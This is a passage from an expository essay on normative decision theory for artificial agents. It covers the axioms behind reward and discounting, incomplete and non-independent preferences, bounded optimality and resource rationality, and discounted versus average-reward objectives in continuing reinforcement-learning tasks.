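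A rational agent doesn't have to be stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In one of his examples, a person might have wine on day 10. If that date is special, moving all of the person's options by a day changes what they are worth, but the person's present and future selves still agree about the wine. Stationarity is useful to engineers because they can then use one value function at every step, but some of the mathematics also holds without it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) includes a Bellman equation for discount weights that depend on the date, provided they have a finite sum, and extends one of its main theorems to weights that shrink faster than exponential ones.

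### One theorem for utility and time

Bowling and colleagues derive utility and discounting together. They set out to settle Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Their agent has preferences over gambles whose outcomes are finite histories. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about.

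The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history h a utility u(h). One could then define the reward at each step as the change that step makes to the history's utility. This makes the hypothesis trivially true, but the reward may depend on the whole history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom because they want a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest experience.

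In their notation t is a *transition*, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and t·A is the gamble A with t placed in front of every history in it. The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, says that each transition t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
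- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B. The agent marks one of them beforehand, and that one comes with an extra step t in front. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which one it marks, even if it likes A far more than B. When γ(t) is smaller, putting t in front multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t). If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) = 0.5, then t·A is worth 3 more than t·B.

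Write ε for the empty history and set its utility to 0. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the agent prefers gambles with higher utility, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its histories, and for every transition t and history h

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

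The reward function is unique except for its unit of measurement. The central step of the proof applies the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history ε as B. The agent is indifferent between the two mixtures, so their expected utilities are equal. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Multiplying both expected utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) is zero, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

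Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the standard model's discounted sum, except that the discount can vary between transitions. Exponential discounting is the special case in which γ(t) is a constant below 1. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. If γ(t) = 0 for some transition, nothing after it counts, so the episode ends there. The axioms do not require a constant discount, and in 2019 Silviu Pitis used an example about a cliff to argue that some rational preferences require one that varies.

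The fifth axiom is closely related to stationarity. Bowling and colleagues show that if every γ(t) is positive and may exceed 1, the axiom amounts to saying that the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B. The agent can therefore ignore what has already happened when it ranks its possible futures.

Many sensible goals violate this axiom. Suppose the delivery robot is rewarded only for visiting every floor of a two-floor building. A visit to either floor alone is useless, so the two visits differ in value by zero. Once the robot has visited the first floor, returning there is still useless, but visiting the second completes the job. The difference is now positive, and no value of γ can turn zero into a positive number. The robot's preferences are still consistent, and no trader could exploit them. The axiom can hold if the robot's state includes the floors it has visited.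 The theorem is therefore best read as a precise statement of what a designer assumes by writing down a reward function. The first four axioms are the only ones that defenders can claim an agent is worse off for violating, and two of those are disputed.

### Agents that decline to compare

Completeness has the least intuitive support of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether anyone can rank justice against mercy, and Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the axiom in 1962. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers can use a reward function to express only goals whose values are all comparable and measurable on a common scale.

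Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against a career in music. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year as a lawyer would make them prefer law, but usually it doesn't.

The standard argument against such preferences is a money pump. The agent prefers the law career with the bonus (A⁺) to the one without it (A), but can't rank either against the music career (B). It starts with A⁺. Someone offers B in exchange for A⁺, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer A⁺ to B. Then someone offers A in exchange for B, and it may accept again. It now has A and has lost the bonus without getting anything in return.

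The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can block the pump by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A⁺, the agent may keep B, but it will not accept A. The agent does not have to rank law against music to follow this rule. Petersen worked out a formal rule of this kind and proved that it protects an agent with incomplete preferences from being pumped. Thornley therefore concludes that the familiar theorems do not show that agents need complete preferences to avoid exploitation.

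Defenders of completeness can object that the rule requires the agent to remember the options it has refused. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same available options may then have to act differently because of offers that have expired. This departs from the standard model, in which the agent needs to carry forward only its belief state.

They can also point out that refusing to compare may be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Suppose a robot cares about speed and safety but has no exchange rate between them, so it makes a change only if neither gets worse. Half its opportunities trade 1 unit of safety for 3 of speed, and the other half trade 1 unit of speed for 3 of safety. It declines them all, although accepting them all would have gained it an average of 1 unit of each per opportunity. An agent that plans ahead will see this and accept them all without having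 to decide how speed compares with safety in general, but it then acts as if it had an exchange rate. More generally, if the agent can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats on both averages also maximises some weighted sum of the two.

This reply supports a weaker claim than completeness. The weights that fit the robot's plan in one building may not fit its plan in the next, and the argument does not require the robot to use the same weights in both. An agent with incomplete preferences that plans well will look like an expected-utility maximiser within a single, fully specified problem, but there may be no single utility function that it maximises across problems. The difference hardly matters for a robot with one job, but it matters for an agent that keeps meeting new problems and has no list of them in advance.

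### Agents that count the risks they ran

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, people choose first between

- $1 million for certain
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then between

- an 11% chance of $1 million
- a 10% chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 u($1m) is greater than 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Both choices involve the same decision about 11% of the probability. They differ only in the other 89%, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

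Siniscalchi describes a two-step form of the problem. Someone draws from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. If the number is above 11, the agent gets a fixed prize, which is $1 million in one version and nothing in the other. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven remaining numbers. An agent with Allais's pattern of preferences plans to take the certain million if the fixed prize is $1 million, and to gamble if the fixed prize is nothing. But by the time the agent chooses, the fixed prize has been ruled out and the options are the same in both versions. If the agent then makes the same choice in both, it abandons one of its plans.

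Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the agent need not want the same thing in both. The objection assumes that an agent should ignore the parts of a gamble that did not happen, and Machina held that someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept this. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser points out that she prefers tossing to giving and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because that child has already had a chance. Her preference after the toss depends on a possibility that did not happen, yet she seems reasonable.

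Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* is a related proposal. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out because it chose that plan, even if it would decide differently when facing the later decision without one. Both agents are immune to the pump. In the urn example where the fixed prize is the million, each takes the certain million, as planned.

Defenders have a reply to each. They say the mother cares about fairness, so a treat given after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given outright, and her preferences satisfy independence once the outcomes are fully described. But a critic of independence can likewise say that, in Allais's example, getting nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. If any difference in feeling or circumstance may count as a difference in outcome, the axiom rules nothing out. Defenders therefore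 need an account of which differences are relevant, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not contain one.

The reply to McClennen concerns the later step, when the agent prefers the gamble, nobody is making it keep to the plan, and keeping to it can no longer affect the risk the plan was meant to deal with. To a defender of the model, acting on the plan anyway looks like a failure to do what seems best. McClennen would say that an agent unable to do this does worse over its life by its own standards, like the agent at Ellsberg's urn that must settle for 1/2 because it can't trust itself with a plan worth 2/3. Neither side can prove the other wrong from consistency alone, since the resolute agent is consistent too. But the resolute agent has to remember its earlier plans and the prizes it has missed, so the filter's summary of the present is no longer enough for it to act on.

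An agent that rejects independence and will not be resolute can still foresee its own changes of mind and plan around them. Siniscalchi shows that this policy follows from coherent preferences over whole decision problems. Under this policy, free information can lower the payoff an agent expects, which never happens in the standard model. An agent that expects to react to news in a way it now disapproves of may prefer not to hear it, so a lost robot might choose not to read the sign on the wall.

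## The view that limits change the approximation and not the ideal

No agent with a finite brain or processor can follow the standard model exactly in any but the smallest worlds. Many of the model's defenders accept this but still use the model to measure how well an agent uses the means it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares the model to Peano's axioms, which determine the right answer to a sum for children and adults alike, even though the best way to teach addition depends on the pupil and no teacher would start with the axioms. I. J. Good and Herbert Simon were among the first to point out how much effort it takes to maximize expected utility, but in their early writings both still treated doing so as the standard for rational choice.

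### How far out of reach the ideal is

A plan for the repeating tiger problem must specify an action for every series of sounds the agent might hear. A four-step plan involves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices among three actions, so there are about 14 million possible plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 489 digits.

A good algorithm need not list them all, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that probably no algorithm is efficient in every case. They studied POMDPs with no more steps than states, and asked whether any policy reaches a given expected reward. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is PSPACE-hard but can be solved with a moderate amount of memory. It is difficult because actions and observations alternate, like moves in a game against an opponent, while the state stays hidden. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega,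 Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that efficient algorithms exist when the agent knows the tables and can see the state, but that none finds the exact optimum when the state is hidden.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the corresponding question is undecidable when there is no last step, even with discounting, so faster computers do not help.

Discounting lets an agent get close to the ideal. If γ is 0.95 and every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can reach 20, but the rewards after the first 104 steps add less than 0.1. An agent that plans 104 steps ahead and ignores the rest therefore comes within 0.1 of the ideal, although planning that far may still be too slow to be practical. The hardness results also describe the worst case. Some POMDPs are easy, and a small counter is enough to solve the tiger problem.

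Filtering can also require a lot of computation. One update may take as many multiplications as the square of the number of states, and a world described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An *agent function* f gives the agent's action at every moment for every series of observations. Its value V(f, E) is its expected utility over a set of environments E, weighted by the designer's probabilities for them. A perfectly rational agent has the best function of all:

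f* = arg max V(f, E), over all agent functions f

This maximum is taken over a set that includes functions that no machine can compute in time. A chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end and return the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian call such a program *calculatively rational*, because it eventually finds what would have been the right choice when it started.

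Their alternative fixes a machine M and compares only the programs that M can run, with all their delays. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best of these:

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

One of their examples is a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. In a smaller numerical example, an agent has three rules for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the agent should run the slowest rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the best choice also depends on the machine's speed. The table gives the expected value of running each rule alone.

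| Rule | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, worth 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 seconds, worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7 seconds, worth 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The original machine should run the middle rule, and the faster machine should run the slowest rule. Running several rules in a row does no better on either machine.

Bounded optimality still measures success by expected utility, using probabilities over the environments the agent may face, but it sets no requirements for what happens inside the agent. The best program may store no probabilities, never apply Bayes' rule and contain no utility function, because the utility function is part of the designer's problem. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality applies to whole programs rather than to single actions. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes play a bad move, which is acceptable if every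 program that avoids the move does worse overall. The two standards coincide on a machine fast enough to compute the perfectly rational action every time.

Russell and Subramanian present their proposal as a replacement for perfect rationality, which they reject as a foundation for artificial intelligence because no agent can satisfy it. But their proposal changes only the set of candidates, not the quantity to maximise. Icard defends a similar view and grants that calling it a moderate departure from traditional decision theory has some merit.

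### Putting a price on thought

A theorist can subtract the resources an agent uses from its reward instead of setting a hard limit on them. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that keeps a solar panel pointed at the sun. The program runs on electricity that would otherwise go to the grid, so its reward at each step is the energy the panel gathers minus the energy the program consumes.

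Icard makes this the general form of *resource rationality*. The value of a program π is its performance at the task minus the cost of running it:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

The solar panel is an easy case because both terms are amounts of energy. In an animal, the same molecules fuel thousands of processes, and using them for one means giving up whatever the animal could have gained by using them for another. Nobody can list all these alternatives, so theorists measure a stand-in C̃(π), such as energy or time, and divide it by a conversion factor β, the number of units of the resource worth one unit of utility. The same β applies to every program, so a theorist can't explain away each mistake by choosing a new β. Icard quotes Simon's remark that an agent's environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". This approach treats a slow brain, like a slippery floor, as part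 of the problem the agent faces.

Ortega and colleagues measure the cost by information. Their agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives the odds of each action before it deliberates, and pays for moving away from these odds. It chooses the odds p that maximise

Σₐ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / p₀(a)]

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from p₀. It is zero when the agent keeps to its default and positive otherwise. The best odds are

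p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βU(a))

To see why, call these odds q and let Z be the sum of p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions. The quantity to maximise then equals (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the divergence of p from q. The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest when p equals q.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, with equal default probabilities. At β = 0, it cannot deliberate and picks the better action 50% of the time. At β = 2, the odds favor the better action by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent picks it 88% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.88 and its information penalty is 0.16, for a net value of 0.72. Always picking the better action would give a utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a net value of 0.65. As β grows, the agent approaches the standard model. If habit gives the better action only a 10% default probability, an agent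 with β = 2 picks it 45% of the time.

Instead of calculating any of this, the agent can draw an action at random from its default policy, accept it with a probability that rises with its utility, and draw again if it rejects it. With β = 2, always accepting the better action and accepting the worse one 13.5% of the time produces the 88%. Ortega and colleagues simulated this kind of search with a million candidate policies. More search led to better choices, with diminishing returns, and the effort required depended on the proportion of good policies rather than the total number of policies.

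In the standard model, randomising never beats the best single action. Here it does, because the formula penalises certainty. (Poor memory can have the same effect, as with the absent-minded driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.) However, the divergence measures how far the odds move, not how hard it was to work out which way to move them. Betting on whether a remote digit of π is even incurs the same penalty as betting on whether 4 is even, provided that the agent starts from the same default and ends up equally sure. The formula therefore suits some limits, such as the capacity of a nerve or a memory, better than it suits limits on calculation time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on how to interpret its quantities.

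### A filter that is wrong on purpose

*Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) penalizes an agent for the belief state itself. The agent tries to keep a drifting position on target, like a hummingbird at a flower, but has only noisy observations of it. The standard solution has two parts that engineers can design separately. A Kalman filter produces the best estimate of the position, and a controller acts on the estimate as if it were the truth. The penalty applies to the information that the agent takes in and carries in its estimate. It serves as a lower bound on the nerve impulses a brain would use to do this.

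The two parts then no longer separate. In very unstable worlds, where errors grow quickly, the agent still uses the exact filter despite the computation it requires. In calmer worlds, it often does best to run the same filter equations with wrong values for how stable or noisy the world is. It also makes stronger corrections than an agent whose computation is not penalized. These keep its position near the target, so it has less to estimate. In the paper's words, the agent "moves more to think less". In a task with three directions of movement, the agent ignored its observations in the stable direction and tracked the volatile one precisely, although it observed all three equally well.

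This partly supports the view, because the calculation that selects the false numbers averages the costs over the true dynamics, so the standard model still determines which errors are worth making. It also strains the view, because an observer who looked only at the agent's beliefs would conclude that the agent was bad at Bayesian inference.

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) consider systems in which a controller directs several language models and software tools. They argue that the language models need not be Bayesian, but that the controller's decisions should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In one example, the controller keeps a probability that a piece of code will pass its tests. It updates this probability after each model's report and requests another report only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

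Their update rule for the controller's probabilities r, after a report z about an outcome y, has an extra exponent:

r′(y) ∝ r(y) p(z | y)^α

Suppose the controller starts from even odds, and a reviewing model approves good code four times as often as bad code. With α = 1, one approval raises the probability that the code is good to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. But if the model is just repeating itself, the second approval adds no information. With α = 0.5, two approvals give 0.80, which is correct in that case. The exponent corrects for a flaw in the controller's table of probabilities that nobody can fully repair.

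Papamarkou and colleagues base their argument on such designs and report no experiments. They concede that plain prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that current systems are held back by their lack of explicit probabilities. They expect a controller of this kind to matter more as tasks become longer and mistakes more serious.

### Deciding how much to think

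In 1967, Savage considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox", which he suspected but could not prove.

One reason to doubt this view is that it leads to a regress. Before calculating, the agent should work out whether the calculation is worth the resources it uses. But working that out is another calculation that uses resources, and so on. Russell and Subramanian see a version of this problem in *metalevel rationality*, which requires an agent to find the best series of computations for each decision. Finding that series is often harder than making the original decision.

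They avoid the regress by comparing whole programs. A program's score already reflects all the time it takes, including any time it spends choosing what to compute. Icard similarly uses his formula to assess the agent from outside, so the agent does not have to consider the formula or try to maximise it. If the resources used by any deliberation would outweigh its benefits, an agent that acts at once from habit already does best by the formula. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, proposes to assess the rationality of an act separately from that of the deliberation behind it, so rational deliberation can end in an irrational act without contradiction.

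These replies show that the standard is coherent, but finding a good program is still hard. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Icard cites findings that identifying the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the task itself, and that evolution faces the same obstacle. Brains and trained machines may therefore not be bounded-optimal.

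An agent may still lose little by not knowing how long it has to think. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, until it receives a signal that time is up. The first run that is at least as long as the actual deadline, together with all the runs before it, takes less than four times that deadline. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline does on the original machine.

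An agent can also learn when to think without a separate layer that makes this choice. Orenstein and colleagues trained a game-playing program to choose each action and how long to hold it, with a fixed penalty for each decision. Across 46 Atari games, it averaged 3.6 decisions per second, compared with 12 for the ordinary version. It scored higher in 75% of the games after the same number of training decisions. Holding actions for longer also exposed it to more of each game during training, but the games with the largest reductions in decisions were not the ones with the largest gains in score. The program controlled only how often it thought, since every decision took the same amount of computation.

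### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the *second best*. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying the others may make the outcome worse. This challenges the idea that a limited agent should get as close to the standard model as it can.

In the tiger problem, for example, suppose that the agent does not discount and believes it hears correctly with probability 0.85, when the true probability is 0.65. By its own beliefs, it should open a door at a lead of three. Under the true probabilities, this policy has an expected value of about −12.2, including the penalty for listening. If the agent is also irrationally timid and insists on a lead of four, its expected value rises to about −9.8. Correcting only the timidity would therefore bring the agent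 closer to the standard model but lower its expected value by about 2.4 units.

Similarly, when the hovering agent does best with a false model and strong corrections, giving it the true model and changing nothing else would make it perform worse overall. Russell and Subramanian also suspect, without proof, that designs that would find the right answer given unlimited time are poor starting points for building bounded-optimal agents.

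A defender can reply that all these comparisons use expected utility. The timid agent is better because its expected utility is −9.8, which is higher than −12.2. The examples refute the advice to improve each part separately, but anyone who compares whole programs has already given up that advice.

For beliefs, some steps towards the ideal are also safe. Suppose that someone gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Whatever the weather, the squared error of these two numbers is 0.52. It falls to 0.505 at 0.55 and 0.55, and to 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.5. Because squared error is convex, moving in a straight line towards coherent probabilities that are more accurate in every case reduces the error at each step. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have used results of this kind to argue that approximate coherence is worth having. Other moves to coherence can reduce accuracy. Moving to 0.7 for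 rain and 0.3 for no rain, for example, raises the error to 0.98 if the day stays dry. And a gain in accuracy does not guarantee better decisions by an agent with other faults, such as the timid listener.

### What the ideal is for

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, distinguishes two roles for an ideal. An ideal can describe a perfect state, where agents do better the closer they get to it. Robert Pasnau understands ideals as the most perfect state that beings like us can reach. An ideal can also be a *normative standard*, a rule that directly ranks the options open to an agent with a particular mind in particular surroundings. Thorstad recommends that Bayesians treat their ideal as a normative standard, which fits the second-best examples, where distance from perfection was a poor guide.

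He illustrates this with people who must name a distant tree that is a pine with probability 0.7 and a birch with probability 0.3. They should always say "pine", but in such tasks people tend to say it only about 70% of the time, as they would if each drew one sample from memory and reported it. One sample gives the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 61% for the majority of three samples and 70% for weighing all the evidence. If a right answer adds 1 to utility and each sample subtracts 0.02, two more samples add about 0.034 and subtract 0.04, so a person who has to rely on sampling should stop at one. This maximizes the person's expected utility, even though one sample is as far from a perfect use of the evidence as sampling can get.

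This view could excuse too much. If every feature of an agent counted as a limit, its actual program would be the only one available to it and would automatically be optimal. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that there is no privileged way to decide which limits count. A small memory seems to excuse a mistake, while a habit of overrating one's own driving does not, even though both are facts about a mind. Thorstad answers that only limits of the agent's *cognitive architecture* count, meaning the part that stays constant across time and tasks, such as the capacity of working memory. The methods and beliefs that the architecture supports remain open to criticism. Russell and Subramanian's division between machine and program works in the same way. It is easy to apply to a mail sorter, whose designer chooses from a list of rules for a fixed processor, but harder to apply to an animal,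 because learning changes the brain itself.

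## The view that agents without a final task need another measure of success

Bounded optimality limits the programs an agent can choose from but still scores them by expected utility. Other critics object to the score. Most of them study reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. They accept that an agent should have beliefs and rewards, but reject a fixed discounted sum as the measure of success in a *continuing task*, which doesn't divide into separate attempts with an end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues give examples of such tasks in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), including routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

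Discounting is the usual way to keep the total reward finite in a task with no end. Consistency arguments support exponential weights for an agent that measures delay from the present, but they do not determine the discount factor γ. The choice of γ can reverse a decision, such as one between a plan that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and a plan that gives nothing for ten steps and then 2 per step forever.

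| Measure | 1 per step | Nothing for ten steps, then 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 |
| Average reward | 1 | 2 |

The preference changes at a γ of about 0.933, where a delay of ten steps halves a reward. Raising γ only lengthens the delay needed to reverse the preference. With γ = 0.99, the agent turns down the doubled reward if it has to wait 69 steps for it. The values are also sensitive to small changes in γ. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream by over 10%.

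If γ reflects the actual impatience of the agent's owner, the owner has no reason to complain about either choice. The criticism applies when someone picks γ to keep the sum finite or the learning algorithm stable, because this technical decision then determines what the agent does.

### Average reward

Average reward is the long-run reward per step, with no discounting. Let d(s) be the fraction of time that an agent following a given policy spends in state s in the long run, and let r(s) be the reward it expects there. The policy's average reward is

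r̄ = Σₛ d(s) r(s)

This assumes that the long-run fractions do not depend on where the agent starts. The assumption would fail for a robot that must stay in whichever of two buildings it starts in.

Naik and colleagues discuss an identity that connects the two measures. If V(s) is the discounted value of following the policy from state s, then

Σₛ d(s) V(s) = r̄ / (1 − γ)

To see why, suppose the agent starts in a state drawn at random from d. The probability of each state then stays the same at every later step, so the expected reward at every step is r̄, and the expected discounted sum is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1 − γ). Whatever the value of γ, the policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the average reward.

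An example from the same paper shows that γ still matters. An agent keeps returning to a fork, where the left branch gives a reward of 1 at once and the right branch gives a reward of 2 later. Suppose the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth step, both branches lead back to the fork after five steps, and γ is 0.75.

| Measure | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |
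| Discounted value at the fork | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Discounted value averaged over the loop | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The agent chooses only at the fork, where the left branch has the higher discounted value. Averaged over the five positions on each loop, the right branch has twice the discounted value of the left. Common learning algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so they go left forever and collect half the reward they could.

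Naik and colleagues conclude that a limited agent in a continuing task has no well-defined objective to maximise under discounting. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every policy, but large problems require a compact representation, such as a neural network, which leaves many policies out. One of the remaining policies may then be better than another in some states and worse in others. For example, a cleaning robot's network might be able to represent a policy that works well upstairs or one that works well downstairs, but not one that works well on both floors.

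Choosing between the policies requires weights for the states. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by where the agent starts, because a long-lived agent may never return to those states. If states are weighted by how much time each policy spends in them, the identity applies again, so γ does not affect the ranking and the measure is average reward. Someone would have to supply any other fixed set of weights as extra information.

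The paper's title overstates this result. A POMDP includes an initial belief, and the expected discounted reward from that belief ranks all policies, including those of a limited agent. The better objection is that this ranking is appropriate only when the agent starts. If the agent can't represent a policy that is best from every belief, the policy it would choose at the start may differ from the one it would choose a year later, even though its discount factor γ hasn't changed. The time consistency of exponential discounting doesn't prevent this, because that result compares fixed plans and doesn't account for which plans the agent can represent.

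Defenders of discounting can answer that a high enough γ solves the problem. In any finite world whose state the agent can see, there is a critical γ (about 0.84 for the fork) above which the discounted optimum also maximises average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learning agent does not know in advance, and many learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that the differences between the values of actions may become very small over long horizons. With γ = 0.999, for example, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1,000, so wasting one step reduces the value by only 0.1%, which can easily be lost in the error of a learned estimate.

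### What an average ignores

Average reward has the opposite fault, since the rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect it. An agent that maximises it is indifferent to whether its reward per step doubles after ten steps or after a million years. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, looks for measures that treat all times equally without ignoring any of them.

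In one of his examples, plan A yields rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while plan B yields some amount c and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both average 1 per step, so average reward does not distinguish them, however large c is. The *overtaking* criterion ranks one plan above another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. The lead of A over B alternates between 2 − c and −c, so if c is between 0 and 2, neither plan stays ahead and the criterion does not rank them. The *average overtaking* criterion uses the long-run average of the lead, which is 1 − c, so it ranks A higher if c is below 1 and B higher if c is above 1.

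Jonsson shows that an undiscounted agent has little freedom beyond this. He considers any ranking of reward streams that meets five conditions:

- An improvement at any step makes the stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- A stream that is ahead over every sufficiently long finite period is at least as good.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged, which is Koopmans's stationarity.
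- Adding the same stream to both also leaves their ranking unchanged.

Among policies that choose actions based only on the present state, any policy that is best by such a ranking is also best by average overtaking.

Koopmans derived impatience from stationarity, but he also assumed a continuous utility function over all streams. An agent can have stationarity without impatience if it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. No one can write down an explicit ranking that meets the first two conditions and compares every pair of endless streams of zeros and ones. Completeness, already the least intuitive of the expected-utility axioms, therefore conflicts in practice with treating all times alike. Average overtaking can always compare the streams that such policies produce in a finite world, so the conflict does not arise for them.

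### What the discount stands for

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. He called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. To avoid infinite totals without discounting, he added up how far enjoyment falls short of the best attainable level, which can give a finite sum. His objection is to *pure time preference*, and it has most force when the later enjoyments belong to other people, since an agent that neglects its own old age may be imprudent but wrongs nobody else. Average reward does not satisfy Ramsey's concern either, because it would allow any finite number of generations to go without. Jonsson notes that both average reward and positive discount rates have traditionally been ruled out on grounds of fairness between generations.

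This objection does not apply to discounting for risk. If an agent has a constant probability h of dying at each step and cares equally about every step it lives to see, its discount factor is γ = 1 − h. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret discounting this way when they describe a run that might stop at any moment. γ is then a belief about the world, which the agent should revise when it gets new evidence.

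An agent unsure of its risk does not discount exponentially. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. Let λ be the constant but unknown rate of death, and let the agent's prior for λ be an exponential distribution with mean k. The probability of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

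∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral from zero to infinity gives the *hyperbolic* curve that psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals. Because this curve is an average of exponential curves, an agent can approximate it by learning values for several discount factors at once and combining them, as Fedus and colleagues did with a game-playing program.

Unlike the agent that restarted the count every day, Sozou's agent does not reverse its choice between 70 on day 7 and 80 on day 8. With k = 1, it values these rewards on day 0 at 8.75 and 8.89, so it prefers the 80. Surviving to day 7 is evidence that its risk of death is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the update by Bayes' rule, which here lowers the expected rate of death from k to k/(1 + kt). By day 7 that rate has fallen from 1 to 1/8, and the agent's probability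 of living another day is 8/9. The 80 is now worth 71.1, so the agent still prefers it to the 70. This gives a reason for fixing weights to calendar dates, a rule that otherwise looks odd.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves this more generally for an agent that updates its chance of survival by Bayes' rule. The agent's plans stay consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, however its risk of dying changes over time. It appears less impatient about distant delays than about near ones if and only if its expected risk of dying falls over time.

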